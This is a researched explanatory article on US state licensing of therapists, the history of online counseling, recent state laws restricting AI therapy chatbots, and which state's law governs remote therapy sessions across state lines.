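# Licensing and jurisdiction for remote mental health services, and what the online counseling record suggests for AI therapy chatbots across US state lines

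## State licensing of therapists and the rise of online counseling

Each US state licenses psychotherapists under its own statutes, and a license from one state does not by itself allow a therapist to practice in another. Legislatures designed this system for therapists and clients who meet in person. Since the mid-1990s, therapists have also worked by email, chat, telephone and video with clients who may live anywhere. More recently, millions of people have taken the same kinds of problems to AI chatbots, which hold no license in any state. Regulators now writing rules for chatbots can draw on about thirty years of remote counseling, which raised some of the same issues, such as clients in other states and helpers whose qualifications clients cannot see.

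### What a license does

A license is a state's permission for a named person to practice a profession, which a state board can later suspend or revoke. Licensing is the strictest form of state occupational regulation. The National Governors Association, in *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), compares it with two less strict forms, certification and registration. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but only people who met the standard may call themselves certified. Registration requires people to give the state their name, address and services before they start, but not to prove any training. Licensing restricts both the title and the work to license holders, who answer to a state-appointed body. The Supreme Court accepted this power in 1889, when it upheld West Virginia's license requirement for physicians in *Dent v. West Virginia*.

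Getting a license takes years. For counselors, Dallas Baptist University lists a master's degree (typically 60 credit hours, including supervised practice), then 3,000 hours of supervised clinical work after graduation and a national exam. Many states add an exam on their own law. All 50 states license clinical mental health counselors, who must continue their education to stay licensed, according to the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Licensure, Certification, and Credentialing*. Most of these requirements give the state evidence about the counselor before the first independent session. The state does not observe therapy sessions after that, and relies instead on the counselor's training and wish to keep the license.

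Scope of practice means the activities that a state's law reserves for license holders. Title protection reserves titles such as "psychologist" for them. *§ 2903* of the California Business and Professions Code (2026) prohibits anyone without a license from practicing psychology or representing themselves to be a psychologist. The restriction on titles is easier to enforce, because under *§ 2902* of the California Business and Professions Code (2026), a person counts as representing themselves to be a psychologist if their public title or description of services contains a word built on "psycholog-".

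The work of therapy is harder to restrict. *Section 2903* of the California Business and Professions Code (2023) defines psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods "in a professional relationship" to help people function better or change unhelpful feelings, attitudes and behaviors. The requirement of a professional relationship excludes much of what friends, clergy and self-help authors do. It also makes it arguable whether a program can practice psychotherapy, since someone would first have to show that a person typing to it is in such a relationship.

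State boards license therapists. Counseling Today, the American Counseling Association's magazine, describes the boards' mission as protecting the public by keeping unqualified people out of a profession, which does not include promoting the profession. Boards set the minimum standards for entry and can later discipline license holders. California's code defines a "licensed psychologist" as an individual whose license is in force, so a psychologist who loses the license also loses that legal status.

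### The separate professions

"Therapist" is an everyday word for several occupations with separate licenses. Psychologists usually hold a doctorate and also do psychological testing. Counselors and clinical social workers qualify with a master's degree in their own field. Psychiatrists are physicians who practice under a medical license and, unlike counselors, can prescribe drugs. The work overlaps heavily, and legislatures have allowed for that. *Section 2908* (2017) of the California Business and Professions Code, for example, let physicians, clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists and others do psychological work under their own licenses.

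States have traditionally had a separate board for each profession, but a 2024 bill in the Utah Legislature provided for a single Behavioral Health Board to replace several of them. Permission to practice across state lines also depends on the profession. PSYPACT, the agreement among states that lets psychologists treat clients remotely in other member states, does not cover social workers or counselors, as Holt, a Harvard law student, explained on the blog OnLabor. Two therapists on the same platform who offer a client the same talk therapy can therefore face different rules about whether they may treat that client.

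### Helpers who need no license

Many people who help with distress need no license, and life coaches are the best-documented case. In 2024 two Utah senators asked the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review to look into regulating them. Its report, *Sunrise Review Life Coaching* (2024), found that no state required coaches to hold a license. The office reviewed the online advertising of about 220 Utah coaches and judged that about 40% might be doing work that the law reserves for therapists. Of the coaches who claimed to address mental health conditions, only about a tenth were licensed therapists. The office also surveyed every licensed therapist in the state, and about a third of those who answered had seen at least one client who reported harm by a coach or similar practitioner. The office treated that figure as an upper limit because only 23% of therapists answered, and those with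 a grievance against coaches were probably more likely to do so.

The Utah office still advised against licensing coaches. A Nebraska test quoted by the National Governors Association helps explain why. Under that test, licensing fits best when the work can do serious harm, practitioners are hard to supervise, the law can define the work clearly, and the general public doesn't already do it. Coaching is very hard to define in law. The Utah office found over 120 titles in its sample, including "Horse Coach" and "Andean Shaman", and concluded that almost anyone who gives advice for money could count as a coach. It also rejected a voluntary registry, because bad coaches could advertise as "state-registered" and the worst ones would never sign up.

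The office recommended defining more sharply the work that only therapists may do and spending more on investigators. In 2025 the legislature passed the definition without funding any immediate hires. An earlier investigation by ProPublica and The Salt Lake Tribune found that the state's licensing division had cited just 25 people for unauthorized practice in mental health over a decade, with fines totaling little more than $10,000. Of 43 Utah therapists who had lost or failed to get a license since 2010, about a third appeared to have kept working in the field, some of them as life coaches. Even among human practitioners, licensing in Utah constrained people with a license to lose much more than anyone else.

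### Counseling moves online

The earliest known organized service for mental health advice online was "Ask Uncle Ezra", which Cornell University started in 1986 to answer its students' questions for free. Paid services for the public appeared in mid-1995, according to *E-Therapy*, a history by Ainsworth, a consumer advocate who followed the field almost from its start. Most of these services answered one question for a small fee, and the psychologist Leonard Holmes asked people to pay only if the answer helped. David Sommers, also a psychologist, instead built continuing relationships with clients entirely over the internet, mostly by encrypted email. Between 1995 and 1998 he worked with more than 300 people, some as far away as Kuwait.

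CBS News reported in *Online Therapy?* in 2000 that Martha Ainsworth had searched the web for a therapist during a long business trip in 1996. She found about a dozen sites and exchanged daily emails with one therapist for about two years without meeting him. She later surveyed visitors to her website. Of the 452 who had tried e-therapy by May 1999, 92% said it had helped and 68% had never been in therapy before. These were volunteers on an enthusiast's site, so the 92% is weak evidence that the therapy worked, but the 68% suggests that online therapy was reaching people whom ordinary practices did not.

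Online counseling also reached people with very little oversight. Ainsworth found twelve online therapists in the fall of 1995. By about 2002 she was tracking more than 300 private-practice sites, plus commercial "e-clinics" with over 500 other therapists. CBS News described the roughly 350 online therapists it knew of in 2000 as virtually unregulated, and many of them had no license.

The National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC), a private organization that certifies counselors but does not license them, was the first professional body to respond. It appointed a task force in 1995. In *NBCC NewsNotes* (1997), the task force's chair, John Bloom, wrote that its members had found some sites that belonged to professionals with years of experience and others that belonged to anonymous individuals or people with fraudulent credentials. Nobody knew whether counseling across state lines was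 legal, or whether credentials for face-to-face work applied online.

The board adopted voluntary standards that year. Counselors were to tell clients what encryption protected their messages, link to the websites of the relevant certifying bodies and licensing boards, and use code words or similar checks where either side might be an impostor. The drafters wrote that there were "no definitive answers" on whether a session takes place at the counselor's location or the client's. Other groups followed, and the *Ethical guidelines* page on Ainsworth's site lists codes from the American Counseling Association in 1999 and the International Society for Mental Health Online in 2000. By 2016, the National Board for Certified Counselors' *NBCC Policy Regarding the Provision of Distance Professional Services* required counselors to check the law in both their own location and the client's, and to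 note the relevant state rules in the client's record.

In the 2010s, companies took over finding clients for therapists. Talkspace dates from 2012, and Oss (2021), in *More Mental Health Advertising, Less Mental Health Stigma?*, puts BetterHelp's start in 2013. The Federal Trade Commission's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) describes how BetterHelp works. A customer fills in a detailed questionnaire about their mental health and opens an account, under a nickname if they like. The company matches them with one of more than 25,000 licensed therapists it has under contract, and the two talk by video, text message, live chat or audio call. The therapist holds the license, while the company that advertises, collects the questionnaire and does the matching is largely outside a licensing board's ordinary authority.

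Remote care was still marginal in 2019, but the pandemic changed that within weeks. In *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) analyzed the claims of 9.5 million people in traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older Americans. Telehealth, or remote care, made up 2.1% of outpatient mental health claims before the pandemic, 54.4% between March and December 2020, and 42.9% from 2021 to 2023. The total number of claims ended up close to where it began, so remote visits had mostly replaced office visits rather than adding to them. Medicare patients are not typical, but *National Trends in Telehealth Utilization, 2020–2023*, which draws on a survey of the wider population, reports a similar pattern. Telehealth use held steady after 2021 and was most common in mental health care. Legal questions that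 had once concerned a few hundred email therapists now affected a large part of ordinary treatment.

### Chatbots without a therapist

All of these services connected a client to a person, whereas a chatbot may involve no therapist. Chatbots are also marketed for different purposes. A therapy chatbot is built or marketed to hold therapeutic conversations. A companion chatbot is built to act as a friend, partner or character. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are assistants that people use for tasks like homework and spreadsheets and, in many cases, for emotional support.

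A chatbot's users may get something different from what its maker sells. *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (CalMatters, 2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. A person who offered services to Californians under that name would need a license.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for support depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 10% reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, which implies about 27 million people nationwide, and 4% reported using them for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A poll by Elon University and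 The Washington Post, reported by Newsday, put the figure at 27% of Americans, but it also counted entertainment and romantic chats, so Pew's 10% is the better estimate of use for support.

The Washington Times (2026) reported on a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million, had sought help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The newspaper named ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which are general-purpose assistants, and Character.AI, a companion service. A law that covered only software marketed as therapy could miss much of this use.

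The public is wary of using chatbots for mental health support. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for depression, 17% thought they did more to help, and a third were not sure. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for support, but they were also the most negative about their effect on people who used them for loneliness, with 49% saying they did more to hurt and 23% saying they did more to help. These opinions about other people's use don't measure actual harm, but they help explain why legislators have moved quickly. At least five states had enacted laws on therapy chatbots by April 2026, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

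Whether a rule for remote therapists makes sense for chatbots depends on why the rule works. Some rules work no matter who follows them, while others require a licensed person whom a board can find, examine and punish. The 1997 counseling standards contained both kinds. A chatbot company can tell users what encryption protects their messages, informing them as well as a counselor would inform clients. The company could also post a link to a state licensing board, but a worried user who followed it would find no record of the chatbot, and the board would have no license to revoke.

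## What state laws on AI therapy chatbots require

States have written new rules for the companies that offer therapy chatbots and the therapists who use them. Eight laws enacted between March 2025 and June 2026 take three approaches. Illinois, Rhode Island, Maine and Vermont require a human professional to provide any therapy that a company offers. Nevada, Colorado and Tennessee restrict what a company may claim about its software, and Nevada also bans some of the software. Utah allows therapy chatbots if companies follow rules on disclosure, advertising and data.

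### Illinois requires a licensed professional

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) took effect on August 1, 2025. It prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. This includes therapy offered through internet-based AI, so a chatbot operating without a licensed professional violates the act if its service counts as therapy.

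The act defines therapy as services meant to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. "Improve" could cover even a meditation class, so the act's scope depends heavily on its exemptions. These cover religious counseling, peer support (help from people who have been through mental illness or addiction themselves) and public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The self-help exemption matters most to chatbot companies because it depends on how a company presents its product. The act does not specify whether a program that responds to users counts as self-help "materials".

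Other provisions limit what license holders may do with AI. A therapist may use it for scheduling, billing and therapy notes. If the therapist records or transcribes a session for AI to process, the client must first agree in writing, and clicking through general terms of use doesn't count. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and must review any treatment plan AI drafts. The act's list of licensed professionals omits physicians, which exempts psychiatrists from the limits on AI but, read literally, also excludes them from the people who may conduct therapy.

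The Illinois act has no exemption for research or for software that federal regulators have cleared. A company would break the law by offering its chatbot to the public as therapy, even if it had run good clinical trials.

### Rhode Island, Maine and Vermont

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) repeats the central Illinois rule almost word for word, but its definition of therapy covers only diagnosis and treatment and omits the word "improve" from the Illinois definition. It also exempts approved research and any AI tool that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed and cleared, giving tested products a legal route that Illinois does not offer.

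Rhode Island's act is weak on enforcement. A state health agency may investigate any violation, but the act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality. The law firm Orrick lists the penalty for the AI rules as unspecified and considers an injunction or the loss of a license likely. Of these two, only an injunction could apply to a software company, because it has no license to lose.

Maine's governor signed LD 2082 on April 13, 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As Orrick summarizes it, the law forbids offering or advertising therapy through internet-based AI unless a licensed professional provides the service. It exempts approved research and AI that the federal health department or its Medicare and Medicaid agency has authorized. A violation can count as an unfair trade practice, and licensing boards can discipline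 therapists who violate the law.

Maine put most of its new sections into existing laws on particular professions. Testimony to the Maine Legislature praised this approach because each licensing board would tell its own license holders which uses of AI the state permits, and the state would need no separate system.

Vermont generally requires a person to provide mental health services, but that person does not have to be licensed. Under the Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026), a company may not offer these services to the public, with or without AI, unless a "mental health professional" provides them or they are part of approved research. The definition includes psychologists and physicians, but also peer support providers, psychotherapists without a license and "any other professional who provides mental health services".

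Vermont's definition of mental health services may also help a chatbot company. It covers only services that involve both therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions, and a therapeutic decision is the final clinical judgment about diagnosis or treatment. A company could argue that its chatbot talks with users but never makes such a judgment. The law counts clinical reassurance and empathy as therapeutic communications, so the argument would probably have to depend on decisions alone. Vermont's enforcement provisions go further than Rhode Island's, allowing the attorney general to act under the state's Consumer Protection Act and private parties to sue.

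### Nevada, Colorado and Tennessee restrict claims

Tennessee's law bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional", a term that existing state law defines (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). According to LexBlog (2026), private parties can sue over violations. The law works like title protection for psychologists, so a company that drops the claim can keep offering the same chatbot.

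As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) was closer to Illinois's law. It would have made it unlawful to offer psychotherapy to the public unless a regulated professional provided it. The enacted law, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), omits that clause. It limits how therapists use AI and prohibits anyone from suggesting in "advertising, interface, or outputs" that an AI system provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed professional's services, or that it keeps users' data confidential as a therapist would. Because the rule covers outputs, a company can violate it if its chatbot claims to be a licensed counselor, even if the company's advertising is careful.

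Colorado exempts many kinds of wellness tools, including those for coaching, journaling, mood tracking and safety planning. To qualify, a tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and must clearly disclose that it is not a substitute for clinical care.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) restricts both what AI providers claim about their systems and which systems they may offer. A provider may not state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care, or that any avatar or feature of it is a therapist, counselor or doctor. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. This second rule depends on what the developer built, regardless of what the developer calls it.

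The phrase "specifically programmed" probably excludes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which can talk about depression but were not built mainly for that. The phrase could still cover a character or custom version of an assistant that someone set up to act as a therapist. Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of school counselors, psychologists and social workers.

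### What therapists may hand to AI

These laws also affect human therapists. In Illinois, a licensed therapist may not let a client practice with a chatbot between weekly sessions if the conversations are therapeutic. Nevada lets therapists use AI only for administrative tasks such as scheduling and managing session notes, and a therapist who uses it for anything else risks discipline for unprofessional conduct.

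Rhode Island allows the practice conversations once the therapist and client have an established relationship and the client consents. The therapist must oversee how the client uses the tool but is not responsible for the vendor's design. Vermont allows AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if the therapist reviews and approves the services. In Colorado, the therapist must take part live in any therapeutic conversation between the AI and a client, but may recommend an app for journaling or "therapeutic homework" if the app meets the conditions for wellness tools.

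Many clients will use a chatbot without asking their therapist. In Rhode Island, a therapist who learns of this may discuss the software with the client and is responsible for monitoring the client's safety. In *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026), Nixon Peabody expects this duty to be hard to apply, because the act does not define adequate monitoring of software that the client uses alone. A cautious therapist might prefer not to ask clients whether they use chatbots, to avoid taking on the duty.

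### Utah's conditions and its affirmative defense

Utah lets companies offer therapy chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones people have with a therapist. It applies only if the company presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law doesn't cover tools that only play scripted exercises or only match people with human therapists.

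A company must have its chatbot disclose that it is AI before a user first gets access, again when the user returns after a week away, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' messages or health information. It may share health information with contractors that help run the chatbot if the company and the contractors follow federal health privacy rules. It must label any advertisement in a conversation and may not use users' messages to choose or tailor advertisements.

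These rules do not settle whether a chatbot that does a therapist's work breaks Utah's separate law against unlicensed practice. For that risk the legislature created an affirmative defense, which is a legal shield for a company that can show it met stated conditions. Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, describes it as protection against claims that the company practiced therapy without a license. To use it, a company must do the following:

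1. **Write a policy.** The policy states what the chatbot is for and what it can and cannot do. It also describes fifteen procedures, which include involving licensed therapists in development, testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterward, responding to emergencies in real time and giving users a way to report harm.
2. **Keep records.** The company documents the underlying AI models, the training data, its privacy compliance, its use of customers' data and its continuing work on safety.
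3. **File the policy.** The company sends it to the state with its name and address, the chatbot's name and a fee.
4. **Follow the policy.** The company must have complied with every requirement of the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation.
5. **Prove all of this.** If someone brings an action for unlicensed practice, the company has the burden of showing that it met the conditions.

The hardest condition to meet may be that the testing procedure must ensure the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist does. A company would need to know how often ordinary therapy harms people like its users. Few companies could establish that alone, and the law does not specify a test or a figure.

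The law also does not require the state to approve the policy or check the test results before the public uses the chatbot. The defense encourages careful work, but the company keeps the technical records, and a regulator might examine them closely only after a complaint.

The protection also applies only in civil and administrative actions over unlicensed or unprofessional practice, not in criminal cases or in actions over the disclosure, advertising and data rules. The state can still sue a company that has filed a policy, and the law states that the defense does not make a chatbot a licensed therapist.

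### Why lists of bans disagree

The eight laws differ in their exemptions and penalties as well as their central rules.

| State | What the law forbids or regulates | Main exemptions | Penalty and enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Religious counseling, peer support, self-help materials | Up to $10,000 per violation; Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | August 1, 2025 |
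| Rhode Island | Same as Illinois | Same as Illinois, plus federally cleared tools and approved research | No stated penalty for the AI rules; Executive Office of Health and Human Services investigates | June 22, 2026 |
| Maine | Offering AI therapy that no licensed professional provides | Approved research, federally authorized AI | Unfair trade practice law; licensing boards | July 2026 |
| Vermont | Companies offering mental health services that no mental health professional provides | Approved research | Consumer Protection Act; attorney general and private lawsuits | June 17, 2026 |
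| Nevada | Claiming that AI can provide professional care, or offering AI specifically programmed to provide it | Statements about self-help products, administrative tools for therapists | Up to $15,000 per violation; Division of Public and Behavioral Health | July 1, 2025 |
| Colorado | Presenting AI as psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed professional | Wellness tools with a disclaimer, approved research, training programs | Consumer protection law, with no separate fine; licensing boards for therapists | August 12, 2026 |
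| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Products that make no such claim | Private lawsuits | July 1, 2026 |
| Utah | Therapy chatbots that break disclosure, advertising or data rules | Scripted tools, matching tools | Up to $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for defying an order; Division of Consumer Protection | May 7, 2025 |

*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists seven states with bans: Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists the same seven. Lopopolo, writing in July, described only the Illinois and Nevada laws as outright bans.

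Lists of these states differ mainly because some count any law against calling a chatbot a therapist, while others count only laws against offering the service. Under the first definition, the list of seven states should also include Nebraska, where LB 525 bars conversational AI from representing itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Under the second, the list should exclude Tennessee and Colorado, which leaves five states that ban the service when no human professional provides it: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Maine and Vermont.

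Colorado's law causes particular confusion because the legislature dropped a clause from the bill. The Colorado House Democrats still describe the law as ensuring that licensed professionals deliver psychotherapy, which fits the introduced bill better than the enacted one. Becker's gives January 1, 2027 as the start date of Rhode Island's ban, but that is when the state's separate law on companion chatbots takes effect. For the start date of Maine's law, Becker's gives July 29 and Orrick gives July 14.

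### California's veto

California nearly joined the states with bans. The April version of SB 903 would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed health care professional conducted it, according to the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *Mental health professionals* (2026). The final bill targeted therapy from companion chatbots, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk* reported, and also limited therapists' own use of AI. It passed the Assembly 74–1 and the Senate 40–0, according to LegiScan's *Mental health professionals* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026.

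Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that Newsom's veto message objected to the breadth of the bill's restrictions, including a requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results. Under the bill, AI could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the score. Newsom invited legislators to keep looking for ways to preserve professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements. The screening example concerns how clinics use AI, so the veto is weak evidence that Newsom wants companies to be free to sell chatbot therapy.

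Newsom did sign AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic, the law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. It also extends California's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots and bars AI from independently performing functions that the state reserves for license holders. Those functions include psychotherapy, so this ban could affect therapy apps. How far it reaches beyond clinics will depend on the statute's definitions and how regulators apply them.

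### One app under two labels

A hypothetical app leads people with depression through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts. A language model writes the replies, and no therapist takes part. The company first sells the app as "AI therapy for depression", then relabels it "wellness support" and adds a notice that it is no substitute for therapy, without changing the software. The new label helps the company most in Tennessee and least in Nevada.

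In Tennessee, the first label is risky because "AI therapy" suggests that the software can do a professional's job, and "AI therapist" would be riskier still. The second label doesn't imply this, so the company can probably sell the app without changing its code, as long as the rest of the advertising is consistent with that label.

In Illinois, the first version plainly breaks the law, since the company offers therapy that no licensed professional conducts. The company could reasonably argue that the second version falls under the self-help exemption, and Lopopolo reads the law as not covering apps sold purely as self-help. But that argument might fail, because the company still provides a service meant to improve users' mental health, and the act forbids providing unlicensed therapy as well as advertising it.

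The first version breaks Nevada's rules on both claims and products. Relabeling may fix the claims, but the app would still deliver exercises for depression that would count as professional care if a counselor led them, and the developer programmed it for that purpose. Nevada's self-help exemption protects advertisements and statements about self-help products but does not clearly protect the products themselves, so the company would have to change what the app does or stop offering it in Nevada.

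Utah allows both versions. The first is a mental health chatbot under the state's definition, so the company must make the disclosures and follow the advertising and data rules. The second probably meets the definition too, because a reasonable person would believe it can help with depression, however it is labeled. In either case, the company would be wise to file a policy and qualify for the affirmative defense.

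After the veto, California has no law like the one in Illinois, but the first version isn't clearly legal there because it could count as unlicensed psychotherapy if the app and its user have a professional relationship. *Mental health professionals* (2026), by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, also mentions recent legislation against chatbots that claim to be licensed clinicians. The "wellness support" version avoids most of this legal risk, although AB 1979 could apply. Regulators can also use older laws, as Pennsylvania did when it sued Character.AI for the unlicensed practice of medicine.

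### The argument over bans

Supporters of bans argue that companies are selling untested products to people who can't judge them. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes Mario Treto, the head of the Illinois licensing department, as saying that people deserve care from qualified professionals and not from programs that draw on "all corners of the internet". The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV) backed its state's law, and its *AI regulation in Nevada* describes a market full of platforms that offer "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Colorado senator Judy Amabile cited lawsuits over deaths blamed on chatbots.

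Some of these supporters also have a professional interest in the outcome. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Mental health professionals* (2026) lists the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists as the source of SB 903, and chatbots could compete with the association's members. That is a reason to check its claims, but therapists are also among the people most likely to see what happens when treatment goes wrong.

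Critics worry most about access. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective new treatment and keep companies from improving their products. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office in support of SB 903, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. Without a chatbot, someone on a long waiting list may get no help.

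Supporters can reply that a shortage of therapists is no evidence that a given chatbot works, and that the company selling it should first have to show that it does. This is a good argument against a company with no data, but a weak defense of the Illinois law, because that law bars tested and untested products on the same terms. Rhode Island's exemption for FDA-cleared tools fits the argument much better.

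Another objection to bans is that they may send people to general-purpose chatbots. Representative Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's law, wanted to ensure that chatbots such as ChatGPT could not replace live therapists, according to Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*. But the law restricts offering and advertising therapy, and a company that sells a general assistant can say that it does neither. Nevada's product rule probably doesn't cover general assistants either. The Illinois definition is broad enough that a regulator might try to apply it to them, though the company would answer that it isn't offering therapy. A ban could therefore remove an app that therapists helped design, and people could still have the same conversations with a general assistant that wasn't designed for therapy.

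The "AI therapy" label may itself do harm. A person who asks ChatGPT about panic attacks may understand that it is a general tool, while a person who pays for "AI therapy" may think they are already in treatment and put off seeing anyone. This plausible harm supports laws like Tennessee's, which prevent a specific deception whether or not the chatbot works. Justifying a ban on the product also requires assuming that people are better off with whatever they would use instead. Researchers could test that assumption better by comparing whether people in Illinois and Nevada, and people in similar states without a ban, turn to therapists, general-purpose chatbots or nobody. National surveys of chatbot use can't settle the question.

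## Which state's law applies to a remote conversation

Every law described so far applies only within its own state, but an online conversation can cross state lines. The 1997 counseling standards left open whether a session takes place where the counselor is or where the client is. State telehealth laws today generally place it where the client is.

### The client-location rule

Under the client-location rule, a remote session falls under the law of the receiving state, which is the state where the client is during the session, even if the client lives elsewhere. A therapist therefore needs that state's permission as well as a license from their home state. The rule comes from the wording of each state's licensing laws, not from a federal statute. These laws generally forbid unlicensed people to treat anyone in the state, wherever the person giving the treatment is.

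New Jersey, for example, requires any health care provider who uses telemedicine with a patient in the state to hold a New Jersey license, certification or registration, according to *MacDonald v. Sabando* (2025), a federal trial court opinion from the District of New Jersey. The statute describes telemedicine as care that bridges the gap between a provider at a "distant site" and a patient at an "originating site". A doctor who practices without the license commits a crime and risks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. In *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the requirement for physicians.

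States have this authority under their police power, which lets them protect the health and safety of people within their borders. Legislatures set training requirements for counselors to benefit everyone in the state, including people who find a counselor online. If the law of the provider's location applied instead, a company could base its therapists in the state with the loosest requirements and serve the whole country from there.

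Applying the law of the provider's location has advantages too. A therapist can learn one state's law well but would struggle to learn fifty. Clients could keep the same therapist when they move or travel. The board in the therapist's home state issued the license and can revoke it.

### A week in New York

Suppose a counselor in Philadelphia, licensed in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, sees a client in New Jersey by video every week. The client travels to New York on business and wants to keep the appointment from a hotel room. New York law applies to that session, so the counselor needs a New York license or an exception in New York law for short visits. The New Jersey license doesn't help, even though the client still lives in New Jersey.

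If the client had joined the call from Philadelphia, the counselor's Pennsylvania license would have been enough. The treatment and the counselor's competence would be the same in either city. If the law of the provider's location applied, Pennsylvania law would cover every session, wherever the client was.

The rule makes the least sense here, because New York has little stake in the therapy of a client who is visiting for a week. Using the client's home address would work better for the trip, but worse for a New Jersey student who spends nine months of the year at college in New York, because New Jersey's board would then supervise care that takes place almost entirely in another state. The client's physical location also determines which police and hospitals would respond if the client were in danger.

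To comply with the rule, the counselor can ask at the start of each session where the client is, which also gives them an address in case of emergency. If the client is in New York and the counselor has no permission to practice there, the counselor can postpone the session until the client is home. The client then loses a week of therapy, which could matter a great deal if they are suicidal and very little otherwise.

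### How a state reaches someone who never enters it

The best-known case about a state's power over a distant practitioner concerns an online prescription. In June 2005 John McKay, a teenager in San Mateo County, California, ordered fluoxetine (generic Prozac) from a website based outside the United States. On the site's questionnaire, he gave his California address and mentioned moderate depression. The website passed the questionnaire to a Florida company, which sent it to its subcontractor Christian Hageseth, a psychiatrist in Colorado. Hageseth issued the prescription without communicating with McKay, and a pharmacy in Mississippi mailed the drug. McKay died by suicide several weeks later.

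San Mateo County charged Hageseth with practicing medicine in California without a license, a felony. Hageseth argued that California's courts had no jurisdiction because he had acted only in Colorado. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007).

The court started from a California statute that lets the state punish a defendant who begins a crime elsewhere and completes it in California, through an agent or by other means that proceed directly from the defendant. It read the statute as a version of an older doctrine, under which a state may punish acts outside its borders if the person intended them to cause harm inside the state and they did. An 1893 Georgia decision had explained the doctrine by saying that when a man in South Carolina fires a bullet into Georgia, "the law regards him as accompanying the ball" until it strikes.

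The court then identified the harm as the unlicensed treatment itself, because California's licensing law exists to stop unlicensed people from treating Californians. It did not rely on McKay's death, and prosecutors did not need to show that the drug had injured anyone. Hageseth knew from the questionnaire that his patient lived in California and that the pharmacy would send the drug there. The court added that a letter or a fax would almost certainly have given California jurisdiction, and it saw no reason to treat the internet differently.

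The decision allowed a trial but did not determine whether Hageseth was guilty. He received a nine-month jail sentence in 2009, according to amednews' *Doctor gets jail time for online, out-of-state prescribing* (2009), in what observers believed was the first such case to cross state lines.

A counselor who talks every week with a client in California has a closer connection to the state than Hageseth had, so the court's reasoning probably extends to therapy. But the reasoning depends on what the defendant intended or could foresee, so a counselor whose client falsely claims to be in Pennsylvania has a much better defense than one who never asks where the client is. The court also expressly left open the common case of a Californian who visits a doctor in another state and comes home with a prescription.

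Jurisdiction doesn't guarantee enforcement. The California Court of Appeal accepted that online prescribers usually hide their names and locations, and that finding them is difficult and expensive. A criminal court can't convict an absent defendant by default, so the state has to bring the person to trial. For some violations, California has relied on other states instead. Its internet prescribing law set fines of up to $25,000 for California residents, but required officials to report anyone else to their own state's licensing authority. A receiving state may therefore set the rules for a therapy session but depend on the therapist's home state to punish violations.

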